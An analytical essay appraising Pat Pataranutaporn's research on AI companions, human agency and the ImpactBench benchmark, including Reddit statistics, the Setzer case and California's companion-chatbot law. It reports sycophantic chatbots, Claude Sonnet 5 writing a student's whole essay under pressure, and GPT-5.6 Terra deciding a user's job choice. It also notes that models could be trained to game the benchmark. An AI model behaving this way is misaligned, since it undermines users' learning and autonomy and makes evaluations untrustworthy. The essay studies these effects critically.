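Pataranutaporn's other main source is r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community that had more than 27,000 members in 2025, some of whom wore wedding rings for their AI partners. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 1,506 of its top-ranked posts and had a language model classify them. In about 37% of posts, members mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, an app built for companionship.

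He told Love on *Life, Automated* that "almost, like, half" of the community had ended up in these relationships unintentionally. The paper doesn't support that figure. Members described an unintended start in 10.2% of posts and a deliberate one in 6.5%, while the other 83.3% did not say how the relationship began. Among posts that did, the unintended share was about 61%. Both figures are shares of posts, not people. Love was more accurate in her narration, where she said that unintended beginnings outnumbered deliberate ones by nearly 60%.

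The posts were mostly favourable:

| Reported in the post | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit to the person's life | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support that is always available | 11.9% |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about reality | 4.6% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Better relationships with other people | 3.1% |
| Clear net harm to the person's life | 3.0% |
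| Damaged relationships with other people | 2.0% |

Pataranutaporn warned Love against taking these numbers at face value. Members may not want to post about bad experiences, he said, and people who are unhappy with an AI partner have probably left the group. The numbers are also rough, since a second language model that classified the same posts agreed only moderately with the first.

The paper overstates one point that bears on his argument. Its overview says 72.1% of users are single and concludes that the technology mainly serves people without human relationships, but that figure includes every post whose writer didn't mention a partner. Some members said they loved their AI even though they had families and friends.

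Some of the posts also don't fit the idea of a companion that needs nothing. One member worried about pressing his AI into a relationship it might not want, and another courted a companion that had turned down his proposal. Fang and colleagues note that people who become dependent on Replika often believe it has needs and emotions that they must look after. Some users may therefore become dependent because they feel needed, which is almost the opposite of what Mahari and Pataranutaporn described.

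The op-ed also gave no warning of what many members fear most, which is losing their companion. Around 17% of posts were about coping with changes to the underlying model. Members wrote about their grief when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and one took on 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the older model.

An independent study found similar variety in these communities. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight of them. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured such posts. Among the 970 posts that focused on relationships, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46% and sexual content for 8%. Fabes concluded that people find these relationships meaningful, but did not test whether users become more or less lonely.

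### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, more than five months before Mahari and Pataranutaporn's op-ed appeared on 5 August. His case became widely known only after the op-ed, which is why they could still write about the danger as hypothetical. Interviewers sometimes tell the story as if the op-ed had foreseen his death. Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, for example, said that the "absolute worst case scenario" had come "only a few months after" the article.

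Pataranutaporn did not correct Barcay. He replied that news of the case had shocked him because "we didn't think that it would happen so soon", so listeners are left with the wrong order of events. He has also given different dates for the email that told him about the case. In this interview he said it came a couple of months after the op-ed, and in the later one with Love he said a couple of weeks.

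The op-ed is about addiction and the slow loss of social ability, and doesn't mention suicide. Setzer's case is closer to another of his concerns, about users who can no longer tell fiction from reality. Setzer's mother says her son believed he could join the chatbot in its world by dying. But a single case can't show how common such harm is. Suicidal thoughts were mentioned in 1.7% of the Reddit posts, and in 4.2% the writer credited a companion with helping them through a crisis.

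He told Barcay that after the case he turned towards psychological risks and worked more on how sycophancy and anthropomorphism affect loneliness and emotional dependence. The trial with OpenAI and the Reddit study both came out in 2025.

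## What does he say about human agency, and what does he want done?

Pataranutaporn worries that people will lose abilities they hand over to AI. Paraphrasing the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, he told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that "every augmentation is an amputation". A tool that helps people do something can also leave them less able to do it unaided. For example, someone who always has a calculator may never learn to do everyday sums.

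Pataranutaporn wants people to decide which abilities they are willing to put at risk by using AI tools, but he doesn't conclude that they should avoid the tools. He wants designers to build tools that support people's thinking and leave them able to think unaided. He says Silicon Valley considers only how AI augments people.

He applies the same idea to social skills. He told the Center for Humane Technology that if an assistant turned every angry message into a polite one, people might lose the ability to control their emotions or talk to each other. He also often repeats Turkle's point that we should ask what technology is doing to us as well as what it can do. He thinks AI literacy lessons mostly teach people to use AI for their own goals.

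Researchers could test for amputation by giving people an AI tool, taking it away and comparing them with people who never had it. Ross Dawson asked about this in Thriving on Overload's *Pat Pataranutaporn on human flourishing with AI* (2025). Pataranutaporn said his group planned to study what happens when the AI is removed but had not yet done so, which means his amputation idea was still a hypothesis that his own experiments had not tested.

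### The argument about neutrality

Maes told the Center for Humane Technology that AI "can actually be a neutral technology", since it consists of algorithms and mathematics, and that the harm comes from how people use it. Pataranutaporn challenged her on air, citing the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He said there is always somebody with intentions behind a system, so people who complain that technology is out of control should ask who let it get that way.

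The disagreement was smaller than it sounds. Maes had already said that designers could make the same kind of chatbot replace human relationships or support them. Later in the episode, she agreed with him that people always build some values and motives into these systems.

The host, Daniel Barcay, suggested that the race for users' attention was becoming a race for their affection. Pataranutaporn added that AI also targets their intention, changing what they want to do and how they want to do it. He gave no evidence for this at the time, but Maes later mentioned experiments, by their group and by Mor Naaman at Cornell, in which AI suggestions changed people's beliefs without their noticing.

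If AI can change what people want, giving them what they ask for doesn't always respect their agency. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. They list designing for such momentary wants as a possible cause of harm from companions, but call their causal claims largely speculative. Barcay asked how a product that serves people's deeper goals could beat one that serves their impulses. Pataranutaporn answered that better technology would not be enough without regulation, civic education and democracy.

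### AI that asks questions

His favourite example of augmentation is an AI that responds with a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They compared judgements made with no feedback, with explanations from an AI that was always correct, and with questions that the AI made from the relevant information.

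In an example he gave Dawson, someone argues that video games make people violent because one gamer slapped another last week. The AI asks whether one such incident means every gamer will become violent, rather than pointing out the overgeneralisation.

People were significantly better at spotting logically flawed statements when they got the questions than when they got the explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that there were 210 participants and that the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

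In interviews he makes the result sound broader than it was. He told Dawson that the questions improved people's ability to tell true information from false, but the experiment tested their logic. Someone can see that one gamer's slap proves nothing about gamers in general and still not know whether video games cause violence. The result also doesn't show that people reasoned better once the questions stopped.

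Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers and cites the experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users.

He also told Dawson about smart glasses that flag claims made without evidence. He said people who wore them agreed more with well-supported statements. But the glasses check claims for the wearer, so they seem more likely than the questions to cause the amputation he warns about.

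### Admired characters and Future You

In another experiment, students took a lesson from a virtual Elon Musk. Pataranutaporn told Dawson that these students were more motivated than those taught by a generic AI, and more eager to learn advanced material. In a fuller account to the Center for Humane Technology, he said the character helped people who liked Musk and had the opposite effect on people who didn't. He presents such characters as tools for teachers, who would still inspire the class themselves.

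He has used this line of research to support opposite points. In their op-ed, Mahari and Pataranutaporn cited people's greater willingness to engage with AI versions of those they admire as something to study to understand addiction. The same appeal could motivate students or foster addiction, so higher motivation alone can't show that a character is good for students.

Future You, the chatbot that plays the user's older self, is meant to help young people think further ahead. Users describe their current lives and their goals. A language model then writes "synthetic memories" of the years in between, which the chatbot draws on in conversation. Another model ages the user's photograph.

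Future You draws on research by Hal Hershfield, a UCLA psychologist, on future self-continuity, which Pataranutaporn describes as how vividly people can imagine their future selves. He says that people with more of it tend to save more money and have better mental health. By his account, Future You increased future self-continuity and reduced anxiety in an experiment that compared it with an ordinary chatbot and with no intervention. Neither result shows that users made better decisions afterward. By March 2025, he said, people in more than 190 countries had used Future You.

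### Where he draws the line on fiction

On the podcast, Maes proposed a simple rule that an AI should never refer to its own beliefs, intentions, goals or experiences, because it has none. Pataranutaporn called the matter complicated and defended role-play, much as he later did in reply to Turkle's objection to the word "I". The rule would also prohibit much of his own work, including Future You, which is useful only because it talks about a life that nobody has lived.

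He told Love that he made imaginary friends as a child and imagined himself alongside television heroes. He thinks an AI character could support a child's imagination in a similar way, but it must not be sexual, sell advertising or lead the child into harm. He also wants rigorous testing, because a model can easily slip out of character.

For adults, he cares whether the fiction keeps them from leaving. Love argued that Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, prepares the hero for a human relationship by disagreeing with him and finally leaving. Pataranutaporn replied that today's chatbots rarely push back and don't encourage users to leave. By this standard, an AI partner could be acceptable as practice for human relationships, but not as a permanent replacement designed to keep its user.

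### The op-ed's proposals, and the law since

Mahari and Pataranutaporn proposed a tax on engagement with AI. They hoped it would encourage people to use companions regularly but briefly, and pay for places where people meet, such as parks and art centres. They compared it to state lotteries that fund education. But a government that funded parks this way would lose money if people cut back on AI. A tax on time would also be the same for an hour of useful tutoring as for an hour of flattery, unless officials could tell them apart.

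They also wanted "regulation by design", which builds safeguards into a product. Toy makers, for example, prevent choking by making toys larger than an infant's mouth. Developers might train models to be less appealing as substitutes for people, or find and remove the parts of a model that produce harmful behaviour. But warmth and patience make a chatbot a better tutor as well as a better substitute for a friend.

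Their most unusual proposal was rules that adapt to the user's state of mind. An AI companion could become more charming or flirtatious over time if the user wanted it to, as long as the user showed no signs of isolation or addiction. They compared this to the rules that pause trading when a stock market plunges. They acknowledged that this would require measuring people's mental states accurately without invading their privacy. A company would have to look for signs of loneliness in its users' intimate conversations, and a mistake could make a companion less affectionate when a user needed it.

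They raised several objections themselves. One was paternalism, which they put as a question drawn from Turkle's work: "Who are we to say that what you like is not what you deserve?" They thought a liberal society was right not to outlaw adultery and that whom, or what, people love is none of the government's business. But they pointed out that such societies ban child sexual abuse material. They warned that regulation might punish people who need companionship or drive companies to countries with looser rules, and said it could not replace efforts to reduce loneliness.

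Lawmakers have acted since the op-ed complained about their lack of interest. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours.

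These rules deal with deception and crises more than with the slow dependence the op-ed described. California's law doesn't tax engagement or limit how charming a companion can be to an adult. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes earlier research by the AHA programme as "a key inspiration" for the California law, but doesn't say who credited it. The claim is about the programme's research on companions, not the op-ed's proposals.

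### A benchmark for AI's effects on people

Pataranutaporn wants AI companies to compete on how their models affect people, as well as on the capability benchmarks they already use. He told Love that a model with top marks in mathematics might be a poor teacher, because it would give students the answer.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The benchmark has 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. On the 460 positive metrics, a model passes if it shows the behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning. On the other 349, it passes if it avoids the behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use.

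He told Love that experts come up with the test scenarios and scoring criteria. In the published version, experts and existing benchmarks supplied the criteria, but language models did most of the writing. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, and the researchers reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversation.

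| Model | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour | Avoided psychologically harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 41.5% |
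| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

The models did worst on learning. They showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of those tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

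That fits his worry about amputation, but the simulated user in these tests is designed to make the model fail. Internal reviewers thought the pressure was significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they rated. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure rates as estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use.

The ranking may also be biased, because Luna, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which came second, third and fourth for desirable behaviour, helped run the test, and a judge may prefer responses like its own. Google.org supported the project, but Google's two models, Gemini and Gemma, came only sixth and eighth.

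A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed 18 of the metrics. The majority agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. Where several experts rated the same conversations, they agreed with one another least about whether a model had supported a student's learning, which is the behaviour Pataranutaporn uses as an example when he explains the benchmark.

The concern about paternalism in the op-ed also applies here. In one test, a user had to choose between a stable job and an offer in another city, and kept demanding a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra eventually told the user to turn the offer down. The researchers describe this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user, but some people would say the model was answering the question.

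ImpactBench scores don't predict long-term effects. In May 2025, Pataranutaporn said he wanted a benchmark to show whether a model makes people lonelier or more dependent. ImpactBench measures behaviours that might lead to those effects. Six turns with a simulated user can't show whether a real person loses a skill over a year. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

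### Labels and warnings

The team turns the results into "nutrition labels" with letter grades so that parents and teachers can use them. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, although their scores are only 0.71 and 0.69. For promoting learning, Luna gets an F and Sonnet 5 a D-.

MIT Media Lab says ImpactBench does not impose a single weighting or name a best model, but an overall grade encourages people to look for a winner. The labels also describe models the team accessed through developer interfaces, but a parent chooses a finished app, whose instructions, memory and safeguards may make the same model behave differently.

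Pataranutaporn also wants clear warnings on health answers. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google showed no disclaimer when users first saw its AI-generated medical advice. According to a fuller version in the Irish Examiner, under the same title, the warning appeared only after users clicked "Show more", below the extra advice and in smaller, lighter type.

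Pataranutaporn told Gregory that AI can invent or distort medical information, and that users may leave out important context or misread their own symptoms. He said a disclaimer interrupts their automatic trust. Google replied that its summaries often tell people to seek medical attention when appropriate. Pataranutaporn offered no evidence in the article that a more prominent warning would change what people do.

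In the *MIT Technology Review* article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, he said that dropping disclaimers increases chatbot use, and that companies escape their duty to give correct advice if they leave users to judge it. But a disclaimer can also shift responsibility, since it leaves users to check the answer.

Love thought the benchmark and labels sounded good but a little unrealistic, because companies can make much more money from models that complete tasks accurately and efficiently. Pataranutaporn looks to governments and other institutions to change those incentives, though he doubts whether they will. He has also suggested that subscriptions should, in theory, give users more control than free services. Maes replied that a company with paying customers still wants their data, and that a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes it harder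 to switch to a competitor.

Maes suggested giving the benchmarks to the models so that they could try to improve their scores. That might give companies a practical way to use the research. But ImpactBench scores behaviour in short simulations, so a company could also train a model to pass the tests without benefiting its users.
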